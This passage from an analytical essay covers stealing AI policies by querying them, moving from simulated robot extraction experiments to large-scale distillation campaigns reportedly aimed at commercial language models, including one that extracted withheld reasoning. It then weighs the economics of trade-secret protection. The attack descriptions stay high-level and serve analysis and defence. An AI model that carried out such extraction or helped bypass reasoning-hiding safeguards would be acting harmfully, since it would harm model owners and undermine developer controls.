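| HalfCheetah | 17 | 40% | 64% |
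| Panda, reach a point | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Panda, pick up and place | 25 | 70% | 41% |
| Panda, slide an object | 24 | 3% | 21% |

The Hopper copy reached 97% after only 5 million queries. Results for HalfCheetah varied a lot between runs, and in the experiment that tested a defence, the undefended copy reached 47% after 50 million queries. The arm's returns are negative, so its ratio is calculated with the worst possible return, −50, as zero. A ratio of 70% in the pick-and-place task therefore means a return of about −20, against −7 for the original.

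The failures seem to have different causes. In HalfCheetah, the thief's guess about the states started very far from the truth and was still poor after 50 million queries. In the sliding task the guess was fairly good, but the arm acts mainly at the start and then waits while the object slides to its target, so the copy mostly learned to wait. This is close to the worst case for compounding errors, because the few actions that matter come first and the arm can't correct them afterwards.

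In the pick-and-place task, the guess had stopped improving, so using more queries to refine it did not help the thief. Reserving 3 million queries for the final copy, instead of the standard attack's 1 million, raised the ratio to about 80%. Changing the number of layers in the copy's network left the guesses about as good but made the returns vary much more, which the researchers attribute to compounding errors.

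On a single graphics card, the original policies for the three moving bodies took between 12 hours and 2 days to train, while each attack took less than 2 hours. This differs greatly from Chen and colleagues' result, probably because the copy here learns by supervised learning on a fixed set of answers. The comparison ignores any limit on how fast the owner's policy answers queries. A controller that answers 50 queries a second would take 28 hours to answer 5 million and more than 11 days to answer 50 million.

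The threat model is also a little less strict than it sounds. The simulators use units in which most inputs are small numbers, so 0, give or take 1, is a reasonable first guess. It would be a terrible guess for a pressure in pascals, which may be around 100,000. Zhuang and colleagues don't establish how bad the starting guess can be before the method fails. For the Panda tasks, the standard guess was already nearly right, so they made the problem harder by starting three standard deviations away from the true mean. That is a fair test of the search, but a real thief wouldn't know where the true mean was. They call these experiments "real-world" in a heading, and the policies did come from independent contributors who had put them online, but the robot was simulated.

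### Robots that see and follow instructions

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, such as RT-2, OpenVLA and π0, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produce the robot's movements. These are the policies that a thief in 2026 might most want, but there is very little evidence on how well extraction works on them. A search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that extracted such a model and reported the copy's return, though one may exist elsewhere. For other robot policies, the search found no extraction experiment newer than *Stealthy Imitation*. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same three attacks as above.

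Related research comes close to the question of whether a policy can be copied. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a general review of model stealing, lists autonomous driving among the fields these attacks have reached. Gong and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that tries to determine whether particular data were used to train a vision-language-action model, which reveals something about the model without copying it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies printed patches that, when a robot's camera sees them, steer the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. In one version, the attacker can submit images and instructions to the policy and read the actions it predicts, which is exactly the access a thief would need to start building a copy.

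Amir and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a distilled copy would be any good. First, the owner of a large robot policy may have trained it on huge amounts of private data from many kinds of robot and many tasks. A thief with a few robots, or with an online service that limits and charges for queries, may be unable to collect enough behaviour at a reasonable price. Second, distillation is imperfect, so the copy will often perform worse and be worth less. They argue these points but do not measure them. The points matter for their own proposal because distillation might remove their watermark.

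Their first reason applies most strongly to a thief who wants everything the policy can do. A thief who wants a robot to fold shirts needs only recordings of shirts being folded. Imitation is also already a normal way to make these models. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026), which proposes altering the images in published robot demonstrations so that nobody can train a working policy on them, notes that recent models rely on large collections of demonstrations. The proposal evidently assumes that people will train on other people's demonstrations if they can. A thief would do the same with a robot as the demonstrator, and would not have to pay a person to guide the arm.

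Two technical features may make the copying easier. The thief already knows the range of pixel values, although random images would still be useless as queries. The models also often predict several future actions at once, which gives the thief more information per query. A copy trained on these sequences is already using action chunking, a known remedy for compounding errors. Nobody seems to have publicly tested whether these advantages outweigh the size and variety of the original's training data.

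### From simulators to products

An owner has good reason not to assume that a policy is safe because its weights are secret. In experiments on several simulated tasks, copies reached nearly the full return without access to the weights, and the least demanding attack took hours. But these policies received a complete numerical description of the state, and a thief who buys a robot may not be able to read all of its sensors. The product's controller may also use earlier observations, so that the same readings lead to different actions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a thief could ignore whatever is hidden, but they did not test this.

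Extraction has one advantage over stealing a policy file. Someone who records Spot's sensor readings and final motor commands captures the combined effect of the learned policy and the hand-engineered controller, and can try to imitate the two working together.

Average return is also a poor measure of a commercial policy, which has to cope with unusual situations, such as those behind the past falls that Boston Dynamics uses in its tests. A copier who records 1,000 ordinary walks has less than a one in ten chance of capturing a situation that arises once in 10,000 walks. The copy could score 97% of the original's return in normal use and still fall on a wet ramp that the original handles well. That failure would matter to an oil refinery operator, though perhaps not to someone buying a toy.

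Copying a policy pays only if it is cheaper for the thief than training one independently. None of the experiments on CartPole or the simulated robots gave an independent developer the same budget and measured how good a policy it would buy.

An experiment on a commercially available robot would largely show how closely a policy can be copied from its behaviour. With the maker's permission, researchers could record the robot for a day, a week and a month, train copies from each set of recordings, and run them on the same hardware. They would report every attempt, since giving the return ratio for only the best of ten copies would leave out the work spent on the other nine. They would test the copies in ordinary situations and in those the maker lists as difficult. A second team with the same budget would train a policy without any recordings. If a copy made from a week of recordings handled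 the difficult situations and beat the second team's policy, anyone who bought the robot could use it to make a useful copy of the policy. If the second team's policy did better, the maker could worry less about customers recording the robot and concentrate on protecting the weights.

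## Copying of commercial language-model agents

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a commercial robot. Developers and governments have reported very large-scale copying of commercial language-model agents, which write software, search the web and operate other programs. It is much less clear how much the copiers gained.

### How a language model is a policy

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the notation π(a | s), the state s is the context, which is all the text the model has as input: the user's instructions, the model's earlier output, and the results of any tools it has used. The action a is the next token, though a whole tool call, such as a command to run a program, can also be treated as one action. Each action adds to the context from which the model generates the next one.

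Training on large amounts of text gives a language model a rough policy, which is to continue a text as people would. Reinforcement learning then changes that policy. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for problems with checkable answers. The model generates many responses to a difficult question, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. For a coding agent, a response might count as correct if the program passes its tests.

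To distil such a model, a copier sends it questions, records its responses, and trains another model to produce the same tokens. For a response of T tokens, the copy's training minimises

L = −Σ log π_copy(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the T tokens, aₜ is the token that the original chose and sₜ is the context at that point. This is behavioural cloning, with the same logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analysed. Javaheri and colleagues use this form of distillation in their experiments and describe it as common practice.

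Someone copying a language model has some advantages over someone copying a CartPole policy. A push left or right carries at most one bit of information, while a token chosen from 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, although most tokens are fairly predictable and carry far less. The language-model copier also starts from a model that already writes fluent text.

Errors can still compound. If a copy edits the wrong file early in a long task, it has to continue from a context the original would rarely have produced. But a paying customer can show the original that context and ask what to do next, which is the kind of help DAgger relies on.

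### Why the working is worth more than the answer

Many current models reason in text before they answer. Each token of reasoning is an action and becomes part of the context for later tokens. Most commercial services show customers the full answer but only a summary of the reasoning. If a copier trains only on questions and answers, the training data omits the long stretch of reasoning that led the original to its answer, and the copy has to learn to produce that answer directly from the question.

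Suppose an agent has to fix a program that prints wrong totals. The final answer may be one changed line. The full record might show the agent running the tests, checking the tax calculation, finding nothing wrong there, and then looking at how the program rounds its figures. A copy trained only on the changed line learns something about one program. The full record also contains examples of where to look, how to use a tool's output and when to try something else, which help with other programs too.

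An agent's tool use is harder to hide from customers than its reasoning, because the customer's own computer often runs the commands and the service has to send them there.

The Frontier Model Forum ranks the copying of reasoning among the most urgent kinds of adversarial distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a test of how much a model gains from training on the exact reasoning. OpenAI trained one version of a base model on complete reasoning traces and another on the summaries that customers see, together with the final answers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The version trained on complete traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. It also did better after a light round of reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

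OpenAI has an interest in this result, which supports its decision to hide reasoning that its customers pay for. Independent evidence only partly supports the result. Javaheri and colleagues tested copying from the summaries and answers that services return to ordinary customers. This seemed ineffective straight after distillation, but once the copies had also gone through reinforcement learning, they improved about as much as copies trained on complete traces. Complete traces may therefore be worth most to a copier who cannot afford much reinforcement learning afterwards.

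### The accusations and the replies

The dispute goes back to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and critics alleged that the company had trained it on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek's researchers rebutted this, as Javaheri and colleagues recount, but the allegations later resurfaced.

In February 2026, Google reported that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", Just Security reports.

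Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation on 23 February. It said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table gives Anthropic's account of each campaign.

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries were for | Why Anthropic named the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grading other answers; replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
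| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision; later, Claude's reasoning | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools | Data attached to the requests, the infrastructure used, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

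In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter to US senators seen by Reuters, whose report appears in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that operators linked to Alibaba allegedly made about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, and the six-week total is far more than Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies together.

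Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who was not speaking for Alibaba. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

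The American government's fullest statement came in September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had named, and said the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also linked particular models, saying for example that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with the agencies' claim, but they may have got their information from Anthropic.

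The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without showing the records behind them. The DeepSeek entry also contains inconsistent dates. It says the company drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released, but two of the twelve models still appeared after the stated period ended. This error makes the list a poor guide to what went into R1, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

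China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign aimed at hidden reasoning. The operators got the models to reproduce reasoning that the service was supposed to withhold, without breaking into a database or seeing other users' conversations. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the company's figures. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. These numbers are far smaller than those for Alibaba, but each success would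 have yielded reasoning that customers normally can't see.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It offered no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to say more "for security reasons", Johnson reports. Outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August. Their finding supports the claim that someone could have extracted the reasoning this way, but it is not evidence of who did.

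All the counts come from the developers whose models received the queries, because only they hold the logs. The attributions to named companies also depend on these developers. Anthropic and OpenAI independently accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes a simple mistake by either accuser less likely. But both compete with the accused companies, and neither has let an outsider publish a check of its logs. The agencies may have unreleased intelligence of their own. The accused companies' silence is weak evidence either way, since lawyers might advise a company to say nothing whether or not the accusation was true.

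### How much the copies owe to the originals

Even if every count is right, the copiers might have built models nearly as good on their own, though their accusers think otherwise. Anthropic wrote that these companies' apparently rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The think tank CNAS (2026) makes the milder claim that distillation helps China to remain "an even faster follower".

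The scale of copying is mainly evidence of how much the copiers wanted the outputs. A few billion tokens are a tiny share of the trillions on which developers now train large models, but a small amount of good data late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the result depends partly on how much computing power the copier has for training, so two companies could take the same outputs and end up with very different models.

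The counts also combine different uses. According to Anthropic, some distillers train on Claude's responses, while others have Claude write tasks for their own models to practise on. DeepSeek also had it grade answers. Only training on the responses is behavioural cloning. When Claude writes tasks or grades answers, it supplies part of the training environment or the reward, and the copier's model learns from its own attempts. The finished model may then act quite unlike Claude, even though the copier has saved a lot of work.

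MiniMax's campaign is the best documented because Anthropic watched it from data collection to the launch of the new model. Anthropic could see what MiniMax asked for and released, but not how MiniMax trained the model.

Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a range of open models. They trained one version of each model to imitate a stronger model's worked answers to mathematics questions, and another by reinforcement learning on the same questions. Reinforcement learning gave better average results over three standard problem sets in almost every case. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which beat either method alone.

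They explain the combination with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model answers a question correctly at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In reinforcement learning of this kind, a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail, because there is no correct response to make more likely. If p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 8 attempts is below 1%. If distillation first raises p to 0.05, that chance is about 34%.

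The measurements fit this explanation. Distilled models were less accurate on a single attempt than models trained by reinforcement learning, but solved more problems when allowed many attempts. Imitation seems to widen the range of answers a model can give, including some wrong ones, and reinforcement learning then concentrates on those that work.

This makes it hard to divide the credit between distillation and reinforcement learning. Suppose a base model scores 30, and would score 50 after distillation alone, 55 after reinforcement learning alone, and 65 after both. Distillation adds 20 points on its own, but only 10 for a copier who would have used reinforcement learning anyway. The accusation that the copier depended on the original's outputs concerns the 10-point gain, but a test run straight after distillation measures the 20-point gain.

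Another of their experiments suggests that a copier who uses enough reinforcement learning does not need especially good outputs. They deliberately weakened a teacher model and trained a small model on its answers. When the teacher had lost 10% or 30% of its performance, the copy was worse at first but nearly caught up after reinforcement learning. It stayed behind when the teacher had lost 86%.

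Studies from 2025 disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better on its own. Javaheri and colleagues cite some in which distillation usually does better, others in which reinforcement learning usually does, and DeepSeek's work on R1, in which each method did better at different model sizes. They also warn that reinforcement learning results on some of Alibaba's Qwen models do not carry over to other model families. Many of the models they tested were Qwen models, but they tested other families too.

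These experiments used questions with short, checkable answers, and the models that received both kinds of training were far smaller than commercial models. A commercial agent may work for hours on one software task, so each failed attempt costs much more than a wrong answer in mathematics. Starting from someone else's traces could therefore be worth more for agents than these results suggest, but this is a guess because the experiments did not include long tasks with tools.

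Copied data might also become hard to trace as training proceeds. DeepSeek's researchers have described three rounds of training in which the model first imitates examples, then improves by reinforcement learning, and then generates better examples for the next round. Javaheri and colleagues think a copier would use a commercial model's outputs for the imitation step. If a copier did so only in the first round, the examples in later rounds would come from its own model, and even an inspector with full access might struggle to tell how much of their quality came from the commercial model.

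### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would be for one of the accused companies to retrain a model without the outputs of American models, using the same amount of computing power, and publish how the two versions compare. It has little reason to do so, and a full training run is expensive.

An independent team could run a smaller version of this experiment with a developer's permission. It would first train one copy of an open model on traces from a commercial agent and another on successful traces from the open model's own attempts. It would then give both copies the same amount of reinforcement learning on long software tasks, and repeat the comparison with larger budgets. If the difference in performance between the copies disappeared as the budget grew, distillation would mainly save time and money. If it persisted, the copier would be getting abilities that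 it could not easily produce itself.

Developers' defences may also provide evidence of how much the accused companies rely on distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If that is right and the accused companies depend heavily on Claude, their next models should improve more slowly. A slowdown would be hard to interpret, because American limits on chip sales could also cause one. Continued rapid progress would count against the claim that distillation is the core of their work, but only once they had used up the data they already held and could not collect more from another developer's model.

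## The economic case for protection, and the case against it

A copied policy can be worth a lot if the original earns money, even if copying only saves time and money. Nobody would pay much for a perfect CartPole policy, but people pay for taxi rides and working software, and a company with a good copy can compete for those customers. Selling the product also gives customers and rivals the access they need to copy the policy.

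### What deployed agents earn

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025, and investors valued it at $126 billion the following February, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though both figures include other businesses. Investors are therefore paying mostly for rides that Waymo has yet to sell, and a rival with a copy of its driving policy might hope to sell some of those rides instead.

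Reinforcement learning is one of several methods behind that policy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the driving software is trained in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions. A separate model, the Critic, also searches records of real journeys for poor driving, and Waymo uses improved versions of those manoeuvres as training examples. The resulting models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones. A thief who extracted the software from a car would therefore get only a small model, not the large ones used to train it.

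Coding agents earn much more. The annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to over $14 billion in June, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a figure of about $81 billion for Anthropic as a whole at the end of October. These figures don't separate the revenue due to reinforcement learning from the revenue due to the earlier training on text.

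Tekgul and Asokan also mention data centres and robots that handle objects as commercial uses of reinforcement learning. Figures from 2025 or 2026 on what a learned policy earned or saved are hard to find for these, as they are for trading, warehouse robots and legged robots. The value of a copy probably varies a great deal between uses. A policy for cooling one building may be of little use in another. A trading firm does not sell access to its policy, and outsiders see at most some of its orders, but a successful copy could quickly hurt the firm because the copier would compete for the same trades.

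### The owner's investment

An owner pays the development cost, K, before earning anything. A copier pays a smaller cost, c, and can afford to sell for less. Suppose the policy stays valuable for T months and earns the owner a margin of m dollars a month, meaning revenue minus running costs. A copy appears after L months, and competition then leaves the owner with a fraction r of the old margin. Ignoring interest, the owner's profit is

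m × [L + r × (T − L)] − K

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The policy costs $20 million to develop and would earn $36 million over its life if nobody copied it. A copier spends $2 million and enters the market after 6 months. From then on, the owner and the copier each earn 20% of the owner's old monthly margin. In the table, the length of time the policy stays valuable varies.

| Policy stays valuable for | Monthly margin before copying | Owner's profit, no copy | Owner's profit, copied after 6 months | Copier's profit |
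| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | $6 million | $16 million | $16 million | None, so copying is pointless |
| 12 months | $3 million | $16 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 36 months | $1 million | $16 million | −$8 million | $4 million |
| 72 months | $0.5 million | $16 million | −$10.4 million | $4.6 million |

A policy that soon becomes obsolete can earn back its cost before a copy does much harm. A controller for a factory machine may stay in use for years, so its owner can lose most of the earnings to a copy that appears after six months. A commercial language model is more like the 12-month policy because a better model soon replaces it. However, it is also easier to copy early. If a copy of the 12-month policy appeared after two months, the owner would lose $8 million, the same as with the 36-month policy.

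Copying also has to be fairly likely before it deters an owner from training a policy. The owner of the 36-month policy gains $16 million if nobody copies it and loses $8 million if somebody does, so training it is profitable on average as long as the chance of a copy is below two thirds. Some copies also take few sales from the owner. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it loses no customers there to a Chinese copy, although it may lose some elsewhere.

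Copying the 36-month policy costs its owner $24 million. Of that, the copier keeps $4 million and spends $2 million on copying. If total sales and running costs stay the same, the remaining $18 million goes to customers through lower prices. Lower prices would probably also attract new customers, which the example leaves out. So once the policy exists, copying it benefits customers a lot. But an owner who was sure of being copied would not have trained the policy, and customers would have had nothing to buy.

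### What a copier saves

Chen and colleagues' attack on CartPole needed about as much computing as training a policy from scratch, yet Anthropic says that distillation can provide powerful abilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. Both can be true if the final training run accounts for only a small part of K.

Suppose the $20 million in the example consists of $6 million for the simulator and the reward, $5 million for data, $4 million for failed runs and tuning, $4 million for testing, and $1 million for the final run. A copier who spends $1 million on recordings and $1 million on computing saves nothing on the final run but still avoids 90% of the total cost.

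The reward is expensive to design because someone has to decide how much each part should count. Spot's engineers, for example, had to balance following commands against staying upright. Recordings of the finished robot reflect that balance, so a copier can train on them without knowing the reward's terms. Using Claude to grade answers, as in the DeepSeek campaign, also reduces the cost of designing a reward.

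The saving on data is less certain. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who trains a new robot policy on the outputs of an existing one takes on "the usual data and compute burden", and that the new policy may lose some of the original's ability. The copier saves the wages of a human demonstrator, but still has to buy the robot, set up the tasks and wait while the robot performs them.

On a difficult task, a copier may save the most by avoiding failed training runs. Tekgul and Asokan assume that a thief can train a policy independently but can't match the original, because the result depends on the network, the settings, the available computing power and chance. They don't test this assumption, and it would be wrong for CartPole. Where it holds, the copier knows that the original's performance is achievable and has examples of how to achieve it. But copying runs can also fail, as they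 did in several of the simulated tasks, and each failure reduces the saving.

Whether a copier saves on testing depends on how they made the copy. The owner's test results still apply to stolen weights that run on the same hardware with the same code, but not to an extracted copy, which may act differently in the rare situations the tests are meant to cover. In the example, repeating the tests would raise the copier's cost from $2 million to $6 million, so copying the 36-month policy would only break even. A regulator who requires every seller to test their own product therefore also gives the original's owner some protection, without creating any right against copying. Copiers of toys can skip the tests more easily.

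Large-scale distillation also needs a lot of hardware. Anthropic says that distillation at this scale requires advanced chips, which is one of its reasons for supporting American limits on selling them to China. So a company short of chips saves less by copying than one would estimate from the price of the queries alone.

### Information as a product

The economist Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that competitive markets are likely to invest too little in invention. Invention is risky, and fully insuring inventors against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. Inventors also produce information, which is hard to sell because any buyer can become a competitor, "since he can reproduce the information at little or no cost". Keeping the information in-house only partly solves this, because using it productively "is bound to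 reveal it, at least in part", as happens when a robot works using a trained policy.

Arrow also noticed that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Hosting a policy partly solves this problem, because customers can try out its actions without receiving the weights and judge whether it is worth the price. But someone who tries enough of its actions can use them to train a copy.

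Arrow's argument is often used to justify property rights, but it also shows their drawback. Once information exists, the only cost of giving it to one more person is the cost of passing it on, so any higher price excludes people who could have benefited. Inventors earn money from exclusive rights by restricting use, and "precisely to the extent that it is successful, there is an underutilization". Arrow wrote that in an ideal socialist economy, inventors' rewards would be separate from what users pay. Grants and prizes do something similar in a market economy, although someone then has to decide which trained policies deserve the money.

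Extraction is a milder problem than the one Arrow described, because copying a policy from its behaviour can be costly. If c is nearly as large as K, the copier has little advantage over the owner. Arrow's argument applies much better to direct copying of the weights, because duplicating the file costs almost nothing.

Trade-secret law gives owners limited exclusivity. In *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991) tried to explain why the limits might make economic sense. An owner can sue someone who bribes an employee for a secret, but not someone who works the secret out from the product. They compare secrecy with patents, which give stronger rights in return for publishing the invention. A patent application has a large fixed cost, whereas the cost of guarding a secret rises roughly with its value to a thief. An inventor may therefore prefer secrecy for an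 invention of modest value. An inventor may also prefer it if they think nobody else will discover the invention for a very long time.

Secrecy also ties the owner's reward to the difficulty of the invention. If a rival independently reaches the same result a year later, the owner earns little extra from the secret, whereas a patent would have excluded that rival for many years. The same reasoning suits policies well, because an owner whose policy anyone could train in a month does not need a long monopoly as an incentive.

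Friedman and colleagues explain the law's tolerance of copying from products by observing that everyone who produces information also uses information from others. A company that loses when rivals study its products also gains from studying theirs. Another common defence of reverse engineering is that people learn from it and go on to make improvements, but this is weaker for extracted policies. Someone who takes an engine apart finds out how it works, while someone who trains a network on recordings of a policy's behaviour gets another network that is about as hard to understand as the original. Customers still get lower prices, but the public may gain little new knowledge.

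The first defence strengthens Henderson and Lemley's charge that developers of language models are inconsistent. If training on other people's writing was acceptable because it gave the public useful products at a lower cost, the developers' competitors could say the same of training on the models' outputs. Developers could reply that a distilled coding agent competes directly with the original, whereas a language model does not replace the novels it learned from. Translators and illustrators who have lost work to AI would dispute any general claim that models do not replace the kind of work they learned from.

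The objection is much weaker against owners of robot policies, because they did not get the valuable part of their product from the public for free. Boston Dynamics trained Spot's walking policy in its own simulations, and Waymo learns a great deal from its own cars, although part of its software builds on Gemini, Google's language model. These owners can therefore object to copying without contradicting themselves.

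### What stronger secrecy laws achieved

When Friedman and colleagues published their article, Besen and Raskind (1991) wrote that they were "less sanguine" about the efficiency of intellectual property law, and that either view needed more evidence. Some evidence has since appeared. American states adopted a standard law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, at different times from the early 1980s, so economists can compare companies before and after their state adopted it.

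In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) studied research spending by American businesses between 1979 and 1998. The law was associated with 3.2% more spending for the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more for the average maker of computers and office equipment. Png found no significant change among makers of soaps and cleaners or of industrial machinery. The gains were concentrated in larger companies and high-technology industries.

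The effect on patents was much larger, with *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) finding that the same law was associated with 38.6% fewer patents. States might have changed the law in response to existing patenting trends, so the paper uses the adoption of three unrelated uniform laws to help separate cause from effect. Companies seem to have responded to better protection by keeping more inventions secret. Since a patent has to describe the invention, the public probably learned less from each dollar of research, even though companies spent slightly more.

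Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that stronger secrecy law disproportionately reduced patenting of processes. Processes are easier to hide than products because customers don't see how a product is made. In their simulations, the lost disclosures could substantially harm later inventions and welfare. Training methods are processes of this kind, since a customer can watch what a robot does but cannot see the reward, the simulator or the failed runs. If owners stopped publishing these, other developers would have to rediscover them.

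Some American courts have gone further and let employers block a former employee from taking a job that would inevitably involve using the former employer's secrets. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, compared inventors in states that adopted this doctrine with inventors elsewhere, and concluded that it harmed innovation. They measured innovation by patents, so part of the decline could reflect companies choosing secrecy over patents. Restrictions on employees might also affect how ideas spread between companies, though economists disagree about whether they help or hinder it. Wang (2023) cites a model by Fosfuri and Rønde in which stronger secrecy lowers wages, making it cheaper for companies to locate near each other, and ideas then spread more easily.

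None of these studies is about AI, and most of the research they cover is decades old. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act also mainly targets improper taking, such as theft, bribery and broken promises of confidence. The results therefore offer modest support for protecting weights against thieves and disloyal insiders, but hardly any for a new right against people who copy a policy by watching what it does.

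### Head starts and complementary assets

Owners have other ways to profit from a policy that rivals can copy. David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why some inventors lose out to imitators and others do not. Much depends on how easy the invention is to imitate and on who controls the complementary assets, the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and customer service. One of Teece's examples is the British company EMI, which brought the CAT scanner to market and within a few years lost its lead to competitors including General Electric.

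Waymo has many such assets. Waymo (2026) describes a separate safety system in each car that monitors every path the driving software proposes. Someone who copied only the driving policy would have to build an equivalent and acquire cars and permission to run them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. A copier would face the same problem with a smaller fleet and fewer customers. Waymo's fleet also keeps supplying data for the next version of the policy.

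This argument against protection doesn't apply to every owner, because a small one may have no complementary assets. Suppose a start-up has trained an excellent policy for folding shirts, and a large manufacturer already has robots in a thousand laundries. If the manufacturer can copy the policy, the start-up loses its only advantage. Legal protection may be worth more to the start-up than to Waymo, though the start-up is less able to afford a lawsuit.

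In *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), Michele Boldrin and David Levine make a much broader argument, that patents and copyright should be abolished. They hold that inventors can usually earn enough by selling first, since imitation takes time and early buyers pay the most, and that exclusive rights let the first inventor obstruct other people's improvements. Their argument depends heavily on how long the head start lasts. In the example above, the owner of the 36-month policy breaks even if the copy takes 16 months to arrive. The fastest attacks on simulated robots took hours, but a commercial copier would also need time to collect recordings, adapt the copy and find customers. Nobody has published a good measurement of that delay for a real product.

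Anthropic's recent results suggest that heavy copying and rapid growth can coexist. Claude Code's revenue multiplied between February and June 2026, which includes the weeks when Anthropic says Alibaba was copying Claude on a huge scale. Anthropic's total revenue then rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, a figure reported by Huxiu, to $16.8 billion in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the third-quarter growth disappointing by the company's standards and cites reasons such as unpopular Claude releases and an impressive model from OpenAI, but does not list distillation among them.

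A competitor that trains its own model can cost an owner as much as a copy would. In the example, an independent competitor arriving after 12 months with an equally good policy would leave the owner of the 36-month policy with a loss of $3.2 million, and no law against copying could prevent that loss. Protection is therefore likely to be worth less to an owner in a crowded market than to one with no close rivals.

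Copying has evidently not stopped Anthropic from investing. EconoTimes reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. It probably would not have committed so much if it expected copiers to take most of the revenue. But nobody knows how much more it would have earned or invested without the copying. The commitments also make a later fall in prices more dangerous, because Anthropic must pay for the computing even if customers move to cheaper copies. I still treat these figures as evidence against the claim that nobody will develop commercial agents without a new exclusive right.

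### Copies without safeguards

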